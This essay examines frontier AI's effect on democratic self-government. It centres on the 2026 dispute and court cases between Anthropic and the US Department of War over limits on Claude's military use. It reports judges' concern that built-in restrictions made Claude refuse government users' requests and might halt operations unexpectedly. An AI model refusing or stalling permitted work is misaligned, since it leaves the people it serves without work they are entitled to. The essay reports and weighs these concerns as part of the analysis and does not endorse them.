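# Frontier AI, democratic institutions and the choice of political futures

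## What a republic needs in order to decide together, and what frontier AI changes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies and projects that build them. Its rapid development has started a debate about the future of self-government, including who should control the technology and whether a country that has it should keep aiming for the same political institutions. Both questions involve AI governance, which consists of the laws, contracts, company rules and public bodies that direct how people build and use AI. Democratic institutions produce much of that governance, and the resulting AI changes the conditions under which those institutions work.

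The main case is the United States, where the debate became public in 2026 through a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of War. The debate comes at a bad time for democracy. *AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) cites scores showing that by 2024 the level of democracy enjoyed by the average person in the world had fallen back to where it was in 1985. The participants argue over political futures, which are sets of institutions that a society could have years or decades from now and might aim for or avoid. One example is a parliament that keeps its present form and employs AI advisers, and another is a state in which a handful of people rule with machines in place of civil servants.

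### Republic, democracy and government

In *Federalist, no. 39*, written in 1788 to defend the proposed US Constitution, James Madison defined a republic as a government that draws all its powers, directly or indirectly, from the great body of the people, and whose officials hold their posts at pleasure, for a limited period or during good behaviour. He complained that writers had used the word too loosely, applying it to Holland, where no part of the supreme authority came from the people, and to Venice, where a small body of hereditary nobles held absolute power. Other republican writers put more weight on law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes James Harrington's phrase of 1656, an "empire of laws and not of men". Taken together, these accounts describe a republic as a state whose public power belongs to its citizens, who exercise it through offices bound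 by law and can take it back by lawful means.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as a method of collective decision-making with a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage. A family or a firm can be democratic in this sense, and the definition leaves open whether it should be. Government, by contrast, means the officials and agencies who hold public power at the moment.

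Democracy, government and law usually go together, but the tariffs the United States imposed in 2025 had only the first two. President Trump announced import duties in February and April under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. No earlier president had used it for tariffs. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and the administration conceded that a president has no inherent authority to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the tariffs were legal only if the statute authorized them. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that it did not. Voters had elected the president, and the government had collected over $130 billion, by the count on the Leadership Now Project's page on the case. But no law authorized the tariffs, and an executive who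 acts without legal authority does not act for the republic, even if he was elected.

The example is imperfect. Three justices dissented because they thought existing law already authorised the tariffs. Justice Kavanaugh thought that tariffs fall within the plain meaning of "regulate", as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. The correction was also slow. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions, so the duties stayed in force until February 2026, and within hours of the final ruling the administration imposed replacements under a different statute. Still, the administration looked for another law instead of continuing under the old one. The judges whose ruling it followed were unelected, but this is consistent with Madison's definition, since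 elected officials choose them and they serve during good behaviour.

That kind of obedience raises the question of legitimacy. A decision-maker is legitimate when people have reason to accept its decisions even when they disagree with them. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if its people have faith in it. Most philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) think faith isn't enough and require some justification for the regime's power, and the definition used here follows them. Legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice, at least for John Rawls, who held that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. But it requires more than effectiveness, since an AI system, or the company that owns it, could become very good at getting things done without anyone having reason to treat its decisions as binding.

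### Five functions, and what AI could do to each

A people's capacity for collective decisions is its ability to learn what is at stake, choose a course of action, carry it out and correct it. This requires five functions: informing citizens, representing them, making law, executing it, and checking and replacing those in power.

Most of the public worry has been about how citizens are informed. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a handbook on the subject, describes how AI tools can check facts, trace where content came from and put official language into plain words. AI also makes convincing fakes easy to produce. In 2024 a Romanian court annulled the first round of a presidential election after a Russian operation had reportedly used AI and other digital tools to influence it. George and Klaus, who report the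 case, also note that some observers find the effect of generative AI on elections so far "overblown".

AI could improve representation by helping governments consult more people. Through the Engaged California programme, officials in California gather residents' views online and use AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, to make sense of the replies. But women and disabled people report less trust in AI tools, so consultations that depend on these tools may underrepresent them.

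Lawmakers could use AI to find common ground among thousands of stated preferences, or to design fairer voting rules. But an optimising system needs a goal, and Pournaras and colleagues point out that there is no established science for choosing a society's goal. Whoever sets the goal makes much of the political decision, possibly before any legislator votes.

Governments that use AI to carry out the law can improve the quality and reach of public services, but they can also spread bias or misuse citizens' data across a whole programme at once. Neither effect is automatic. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that tried a fraud-detection system. The model flagged firms as fraudulent and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but follow-up stalled because the department had no clear process for acting on the flags.

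Citizens of a republic need to be able to check and replace those in power. Civil-society groups already use computational tools to map covert propaganda, and AI makes that work easier. It also makes it easier for officials to surveil and profile people, and people who expect their rulers to be watching are less likely to organise against them.

These functions depend on one another, so improving one can weaken the whole. In April 2025 the president raised the "reciprocal" tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent and, the next day, to 125 percent. The courts took until the following February to decide whether he could impose it at all. If AI speeds up the executive but not legislatures and courts, the gap in speed between them widens, even if every individual service gets better.

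### The narrow corridor

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson use the term "narrow corridor" for the condition in which state and society are each strong enough to hold the other in check. Outside it, the state is either too strong for society to check or too weak to govern. In an interview with Prospect, Robinson gave China as an example of the state dominating society, and Yemen and Lebanon as examples of the reverse. Freedom also suffers where no state keeps the peace, because people tend to keep it themselves through restrictive customs, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms".

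Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turned the idea into a formal model. An elite builds state capacity, such as the ability to collect taxes and enforce rules, while society builds its capacity to organise and act together. Both kinds of capacity make the country more productive, and each also helps its side compete for the power to set policy. Chance also affects who wins. Adding capacity becomes easier once a side has passed a threshold, so early advantages grow.

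Under these assumptions, a country in the model can settle into one of three outcomes. It becomes a despotic state if the elite starts well ahead of society, and a weak state if society starts well ahead of the elite. If they start fairly evenly matched, each has to keep building its strength to keep up with the other, and the country becomes what Acemoglu and Robinson call an inclusive state. The inclusive state ends up with more state capacity than the despotic one, because an elite that already dominates society has little reason to invest further.

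For AI, the most useful result is that strengthening the state can move a weak state into the corridor but can also push a balanced country out of it into despotism. If AI makes the state more capable, whether that is good or bad therefore depends on where the country stands. Bullock and colleagues argue that very capable AI could push a free society out of the corridor in either direction, toward despotism or toward a state that is too weak.

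The evidence for the model is limited. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate it with Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro, which shows how the mechanism could have worked in three places but not how often it does. The model also has only two players, the state and society. A frontier AI company counts as part of society when it refuses a ministry, but adds to the strength of the state when it sells to one. Acemoglu himself would probably distrust any attempt to design a solution. He said in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* that true democracy and liberty come from people mobilising and defending their liberties, not from "clever institutional design".

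How strongly AI affects a republic, and in whose favour, depends on what it can do and who controls it. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) reports that by late 2026 AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, do valuable work in software and science, and that AI does part of the work of building more AI. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to figures that Our World in Data published on 2 December 2026, and few organisations build the largest models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has the highest estimate, about 940 septillion calculations, and the top seven models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the 1,102 notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so the true list of leaders may be somewhat longer. The list may also change,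 and *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz 2026) describes four possible markets, depending on whether entry stays expensive and whether models become interchangeable. They range from one in which many more companies catch up with the frontier to one that only the largest technology firms can afford.

### Three claims that the debate runs together

People arguing about AI and democracy often move quickly from the claim that AI will change which institutions are workable to the claims that it should therefore change which ones people aim for, and that they should act on this now. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

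The prediction is easy to believe because something similar has happened before. Madison used the word "democracy" for direct rule by the assembled people, and he thought it possible only in a small territory, since citizens had to meet regularly to make law (National Affairs' *What Is a Republic?* sets out his reasoning). Telephones and the internet have removed that limit, so Americans could now vote on every bill from home. This does not mean they should, because advances in communications make direct rule possible without showing that it is better than rule through representatives.

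The same difference arises with AI. Suppose a system came to write better laws than a legislature does, by nearly everyone's standards. People who value democracy only for its results would have a reason to let the system draft laws, and perhaps to hand over more than that, while people who value an equal say for its own sake could agree that its laws would be better and still want to leave the legislature's role unchanged.

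Republicans give a third answer, based on their standard example of a slave with a kindly master. The master hardly ever interferes, but the slave is still unfree because the master could start tomorrow and nothing would stop him. By this reasoning, a benevolent machine remains a master until somebody controls it. Republicans disagree about what counts as control. Some think it is enough that effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain the power. Others think the people under the power must control it themselves, with equal shares. An AI system that always followed published rules might satisfy the first group but not the second, so even people who agree that freedom means having no master could disagree about whether to live under it.

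A prediction that an existing institution will stop working seems to give a stronger reason for choosing a political aim than other predictions do, because nobody can sensibly aim for what cannot be done. But it rules out only one option and does not show which of the others is best. It also holds only if the use of AI is left as it is. If machine-written letters made public consultations useless, a country could replace the consultations or restrict the letters.

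The case for acting now also assumes that waiting would do more harm than acting on present knowledge. The usual argument for this is path dependence, which means that early choices make some later choices easier and others harder. In the extreme case, called lock-in, an arrangement becomes very hard to change whether or not people still want it. The argument has some support. George and Klaus cite a California report on frontier AI for the point that early design choices will shape governance problems long afterwards, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model a society finds despotism harder to leave the longer it has been there. But path dependence is also a reason to hesitate, because a badly chosen new institution can lock in as firmly as a bad old one, and nobody knows which of Gahntz's four markets the institution would have to govern. The assumption that waiting is worse is easier to defend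 for steps that prevent a loss of control than for founding something permanent.

Four positions have formed in this debate. The first is that elected government must have the final say over frontier AI, because citizens can vote out officials but not a company's executives. The second is that people should build new institutions with AI, because the inherited ones cannot keep up and better ones are becoming possible. The third, more conservative position is that AI should be fitted to existing democratic institutions, because new ones would have to build checks and earn legitimacy from nothing. The fourth is that the choice of political future should stay open, so that people who understand AI better than anyone does today can still make it.

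## The view that elected government must have the final say over frontier AI

People who hold this view think no company should be able to overrule elected officials on what the state does with frontier AI. This question arose in the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. The department wanted the company to drop two limits on the military's use of its model Claude.

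### The contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other uses. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI kill without a human making the decision. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition and could not see what the department did with the model.

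In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers had not provided for in existing law.

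Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to every department contract for AI on 9 January 2026, ordering that each include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

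At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael was still emailing Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

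### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on a 2010 statute that lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive defence systems, and on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March, and has so far won one case and lost the other.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin heard the case under the 2010 law. She suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin took this to mean covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its contract terms openly. The designation rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the summer the government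 no longer defended that warning. Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department tests each new version before using it.

The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin traced this distrust to the company's public criticism. She cited Hegseth's post of 27 February, in which he complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and noted that the record contained no mention of a supply chain risk from before the quarrel reached the press. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against speech and had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. She also stressed that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

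The case under the 2018 law went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which instead leaned toward the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. The judges weighed a limited financial harm to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Department of War obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

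On 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Rao upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority relied partly on Claude's behaviour. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two judges noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The parties had also disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. On free speech, the majority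 found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department thought essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

Henderson read the statute much as Lin had read the older one. In her view, it covers suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that she thought the statute's history showed a concern with hostile states, which are very different from a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

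The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but they describe the built-in restrictions quite differently. The refusals Lin examined occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This looks more like a mistake about which product to install than an attempt to control the state. But the majority's worry doesn't depend on motive, since a model that refuses an order in battle does the same damage whether or not its maker intended the refusal. The legal question is whether Congress had that kind of failure in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that Congress's own words describe other threats.

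Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nothing suggests hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the military and its contractors may not use Claude for defence work, but other agencies may use it.

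### The case for a final public say

Hegseth and Trump presented the dispute as a question of who rules. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the President and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the destiny of the armed forces. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the department obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. MeriTalk reported that when the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche posted that military authority and operational control belong to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company".

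The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a calmer case in court, arguing that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the President and the people. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Judge Katsas took a similar view, writing that "in our Republic" the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks.

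This was a minority position among the outside briefs filed with the D.C. Circuit: only the institute's supported the government, while fifteen supported Anthropic. Some of the fifteen came from groups with an obvious interest, such as technology trade associations and employees of rival AI companies. But one came from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, who had held the authority that Hegseth said he was defending. The signatories of another included Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

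Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had already published a fuller argument on 2 March, three days after the two posts. In *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), he began with Amodei's own comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. He argued that if AI is that powerful, whoever decides how the military may use it holds a power that no state can safely leave in private hands. He added that a democracy has a further reason to object, because voters can remove the officials who make such decisions but not a chief executive. He concluded that Anthropic's position was "fundamentally misaligned with reality".

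Thompson argues as a realist, so part of the argument is a prediction that a state will move against any rival source of power it sees inside its borders. Hegseth signed the designation the day after the essay appeared, which supports the prediction. But correctly predicting what governments will do is not a reason to approve of it, so Thompson needs the point about voters to show that the government ought to win.

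### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons goes

Amodei can hardly object to a comparison that he made himself, but someone who regards AI as an ordinary technology can. That person will see an ordinary contract dispute, in which a customer who dislikes the terms should buy from another supplier.

The government acted as if the comparison held in at least one way, because it found the technology hard to give up. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and he considered compelling the company to supply it. In April, weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity. The National Security Agency began using it around the same time, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. White House officials also discussed with Amodei how they might collaborate.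 Lin thought this undercut the claim that Anthropic was a security threat. It also supports Thompson, since the government evidently thought Anthropic had something important if it kept trying to work with the company just after blacklisting it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is a weaker guide to how much the state should control. Nuclear weapons have one kind of use and very few possible customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic in alarm after the measures of February and March, and the agencies that cut off Claude on Trump's instructions included the federal housing finance regulator. Such customers mostly use language models for work that has nothing to do with force. The comparison therefore supports public control over particular uses, such as weapons and intelligence, much better than control over everything the company sells. Hegseth's order of 27 February,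 which told defence contractors to end all business with Anthropic, went far beyond any military use.

The argument for a public decision is stronger for Amodei's limit on surveillance than for his limit on autonomous weapons. The weapons limit was largely a judgement about reliability, like the one an aircraft manufacturer makes when it sets a maximum load. The manufacturer usually knows more than the buyer about the product's reliability, and it can remove the limit when the product improves. However, the department tests each model itself, and a government at war may knowingly accept a risk that a cautious supplier would not. The surveillance limit was a political judgement about what a state should be able to do to its own citizens, and Anthropic has no special knowledge that would settle that question. Even so, many people who care about democracy would like the surveillance limit better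 than the weapons limit.

When the United States faced the same problem with nuclear technology, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission. State ownership of AI would be the closest equivalent, but the precedent supports a decision by the legislature even if it chooses something short of that. In the dispute with Anthropic, one department made the decision, and Congress had passed no law on either limit.

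### Refusing to sell and holding a veto

A veto stops something from happening, as when a permanent member of the UN Security Council blocks a resolution and the other members have no other council to turn to. A customer whose supplier refuses, however, can usually go to another supplier. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. By September, according to Constantin, it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

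Contracts often restrict use. Software licences, for example, commonly limit who may run a program and for what purposes, and a buyer who accepts those terms does not give up any power to govern. The department had worked under these two limits for about two years. During that time it cleared Anthropic for secret work after 18 months of vetting, and it never identified the limits as a security problem before March 2026. On this account, Anthropic used any supplier's right to refuse a sale and did not take on any governing power.

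That reply is a good one, but some of the evidence goes against it. Michael stated in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer to loosen the limits. In a sense it was, but it would also have given the company more power in practice. A commander can plan around a fixed rule because he knows in advance what he may not do with Claude. If exceptions are granted by telephone, a company executive decides during the operation, perhaps in minutes, whether a particular mission goes ahead with Claude, which is much closer to a veto than the written limits were.

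Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the department's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. Nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it. Still, officers would understandably dislike the executive's remark.

How much power a refusal gives a supplier also depends on how many other suppliers there are and how quickly the customer can switch to them. The phase-out was to take six months, and a military that rejects a supplier's terms in the middle of a war cannot simply wait. With several interchangeable models on the market, Anthropic's limits caused the department some inconvenience. If one company were far ahead, or if all the leading companies adopted the same limits, a refusal to sell would decide what the state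 could do. Few organisations build the largest models, so it is realistic to worry that they might all adopt the same limits, although this did not happen in 2026. The charge of a private veto is more convincing as a warning about a concentrated market than as a description of what Anthropic did.

The government also had narrower ways to protect itself. Constantin reports that in June a presidential memorandum barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on unless the government approves first. This directly addresses the fear of a model failing during an operation, while leaving companies free to say in advance what they will not sell and to criticise the government.

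The position has a moderate and a strong version, which are easy to confuse. On the moderate version, officials decide what the military does and which suppliers it uses, and a company that dislikes their decisions can walk away. Amodei accepted most of this in his February statement. The strong version adds that a company may not walk away, or faces heavy penalties if it does. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act and his order that contractors stop trading with Anthropic both belong to the strong version. Most of the arguments from democratic accountability support only the moderate version. Defenders of the strong version would also have to show that citizens can't govern themselves unless the state can command the work of people who refuse to take part, which would require an argument similar to the one for conscription.

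### What "lawful" leaves open

The demand for "all lawful uses" sounds modest, since the company would only have to leave the limits to the law. The department said it wanted neither of the things Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

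The dispute between the department and Anthropic makes sense only if the law on mass surveillance is unclear in some cases. If such surveillance were plainly illegal, a contract forbidding it would not restrict the department any further, and it is hard to see why the department would have fought so hard to remove the words or why Anthropic would have insisted on keeping them. Amodei argued that AI changes what officials can do within existing law, partly because it makes surveillance so much cheaper. Somebody has to decide what is lawful in the unclear cases. Under the department's clause, its own lawyers would decide first, and a court might decide much later if anyone found out. Under Anthropic's terms, the company would also have had some say.

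Those who want the elected government to decide can reply, without relying on trust in the lawyers, that the people's representatives can change a law that is out of date. They add that a company that fills the gap with its own rule makes law for everyone without being asked, and reduces the pressure on Congress to act. This argument has some merit, but it also applies to the department, because a secretary who decides the unclear cases alone is also filling a gap that Congress left.

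Some of the government's actions against Anthropic had no basis in law. An analysis in Lawfare found no apparent statutory basis for Trump's government-wide ban. The 2018 act could have authorised a ban, but only if the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence had issued their own orders, after Anthropic had received 30 days' notice and an opportunity to respond. In the California case, the government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors and did not try to defend it. As with the 2025 tariffs, winning an election did not give the government the legal authority it lacked.

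The designation under the 2018 act is different because Congress gave the Secretary discretion to exclude suppliers, and two of the three judges held that he stayed within it. If the full court agrees, elected representatives did authorise the decision, although in general terms and eight years before anyone applied the law to an American AI company over its terms of use. Critics of the ruling think this stretches the delegation too far. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand.

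### Officials whom voters can remove

Thompson relies on a real difference between how Hegseth and Amodei are held accountable. Hegseth, who complained of "unelected tech executives", is unelected himself, but an elected president can dismiss him, which is enough for Madison's definition of a republic. Amodei answers to a board, investors and customers, many of whom are not American citizens, and none of them can remove him through a public election.

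The view is weaker in practice than in principle. A president in his second term can't stand again, so voters can punish only his party. They choose between candidates who differ on many issues, so they can't vote on the use of AI in surveillance alone. Much of what the military does with AI is secret, and voters can't hold officials to account for what they don't know about. None of this makes Amodei any more accountable. But between elections, citizens depend on legislatures, courts and public criticism to hold officials in check, and the Anthropic case shows how each of these worked under pressure.

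The 2010 law requires the Secretary to tell committees of Congress which milder measures he considered before making a designation, and why they were inadequate. Hegseth sent six identical letters, but Lin found no such discussion in them, which left the committees with only his conclusion and little to examine. The courts did more, but they acted slowly and reached opposite results. The D.C. Circuit was openly reluctant to supervise a military decision in wartime.

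Public criticism matters most for Thompson's argument, because voters can make sensible decisions about removing officials only if they hear what those officials have done wrong. Companies that build frontier AI know a good deal about what it can do and how governments want to use it. At the hearing in California, the judge asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told the court that the measures threatened to chill professional debate about the technology. In its petition to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

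If Lin was right about the government's motive, officials who claimed to speak for the voters were also making it harder for voters to learn about their conduct. The D.C. majority, looking at largely the same events, saw the department enforcing a contract term, with nobody's speech at stake. Lin's reading is hard to dismiss, at least for the measures of 27 February, because Hegseth expressly tied them to Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology.

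### Limits that are wise and still unaccountable

Someone may agree with both of Anthropic's limits and still think that Anthropic should not be the one to set them. This is the most durable part of the position, because it holds however badly the government is found to have behaved. It resembles the republican complaint about the kindly master. A company that forbids mass surveillance today could forbid something else next year, such as the enforcement of immigration law or the defence of an ally, and citizens who applauded the first limit would have no more say over the second than anyone else. They would depend on the company's good judgement and have no way to correct it when it fails.

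Anthropic's defenders can answer that the threat comes from the state, not the company. A contract term that stops the state from spying on Americans checks the most powerful body in the country without giving the company any power to spy on them. Free societies have always depended on private people who refuse to cooperate with the state. A printer, for example, does not need to win an election before refusing to print the government's propaganda.

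That answer defends Anthropic's right to refuse, but it does much less to show that citizens can rely on the refusal. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions in the negotiations, and nobody outside the company could have made it keep the last two. Hours after the Pentagon said it would break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the department with AI. A supplier's limit can disappear when the supplier changes its mind or the customer changes supplier, so even people who think both limits are wise have a reason to want them in a statute. A statute would also remove the complaint about unelected executives, because the department would be obeying Congress.

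Legislatures elsewhere have left the same gap. The European Union's AI Act exempts AI whose only use is in defence or national security, so, as Constantin points out, a European company that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on.

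## The view that new institutions should be built with AI

A statute on military AI would have to pass Congress, and Dean Ball thinks Americans who seriously want something done have stopped counting on Congress to act. Ball was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later signed one of the briefs for Anthropic. He explained his view in *Clawed*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, on 2 March 2026. He thinks the American republic "as we know it" is dying and AI will help build whatever comes next, so people should start deciding what they want that to be.

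### Ball's argument, step by step

Ball grants the department more than most of Anthropic's defenders do. He accepts contract terms about what a product can safely do, but thinks private firms probably should not use contracts to set policy for the military. In a republic, people who want a new policy are supposed to pass a law, but Ball calls this "increasingly a joke in contemporary America". He says people who care about a result now look for some other legal route and expect the law perhaps 15 years later. He exaggerates a little, since this describes Congress much better than the states. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, and Ball told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that he supported it.

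Ball also observes that power has moved to improvised executive action. His explanation is that a president can be sure only of his own term, so he pushes every goal through the powers he already holds, whether or not they suit the purpose. Both sides in the Anthropic dispute fit this description, since the company wrote a rule about surveillance into a software contract and the department answered with laws on supply chain security. In an EconTalk interview (2026) ten days later, Ball said Anthropic should have refused to sell anything until Congress had legislated. This is hard to reconcile with his diagnosis, because a company that took the advice might have waited 15 years.

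Ball then writes that public institutions behaved "erratically, maliciously, and without strategic clarity" in what he calls the first major public debate about who should control frontier AI. The erratic behavior is documented. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, the department's negotiator wrote that a deal was close. Malice is a claim about motive, and the two courts later disagreed about the motive. Only one sided with Anthropic. Ball was writing before any judge had ruled. On EconTalk he called the courts the one functioning branch, and the host, Russ Roberts, said he would be shocked if they did not side with Anthropic.

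Ball also makes two forecasts. He thinks the machinery of the republic is in such disrepair that "it is hard to see how it lasts", and he strongly suspects that advanced AI will pervade its successor. Either forecast could come true without the other. AI could be part of every public office in 2040 with the Constitution still in force, or the republic could decay for reasons that have little to do with AI. His evidence for the decay is mostly his own sense that the republic has declined for about 20 years under both parties, and he refuses to blame Trump alone. When people objected that elections still work, he replied that elections are the easiest part of a republic to verify and therefore the last part anyone would dare to tamper with. He may be right, but if working elections don't count against his forecast, it is hard to test without knowing what would.

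The last step in the argument is a value judgement. Ball tells his readers to choose which futures they will fight for, which they can live with and which they will fight against, and to stop assuming that democratic control of AI means control by the government. A reader could accept all his earlier observations and still decide to spend the next decade repairing Congress. Ball's own preference rests partly on comparing the dangers of private companies and the state. He explained on EconTalk that companies, unlike the state, have no monopoly on legitimate violence. He added that he might trust the executive with AI more if this were 1923.

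He is also less revolutionary than his talk of a dying republic suggests. He still wants laws that limit how the government uses AI, whatever the government becomes. He told Mounk that he is "quite skeptical" about changing democracy itself and would first like to see AI spread through many other areas of life.

### A small state with an automated administration

In an interview with 80,000 Hours in September 2025, Ball had described the kind of state he hopes for. When the United States began, he said, the federal government had about 1,000 employees, fewer than OpenAI has now. He said that once artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) arrives, government could again be much smaller and closer to its 18th-century form, because machines would run the "massive technocracy" that has grown up since. People would still make the decisions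 he regards as political. In a war, they would decide whether to fight, what outcome they wanted and how to de-escalate, while machines would choose and position the equipment. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised part of the reasoning by asking why people should extend ageing institutions if AGI might make entirely new designs possible.

Ball called this his "hopeful view" and an "ideal end state", so it combines a forecast about automation with a preference for small government. In the same interview he described a future he fears, in which AIs do the work now done in Washington, a few people at the top of the government have "weird political fights", and most other people have little economic role. Government is organised in almost the same way in both futures, so the difference is probably whether ordinary people still have enough income and power of their own to make those at the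 top listen.

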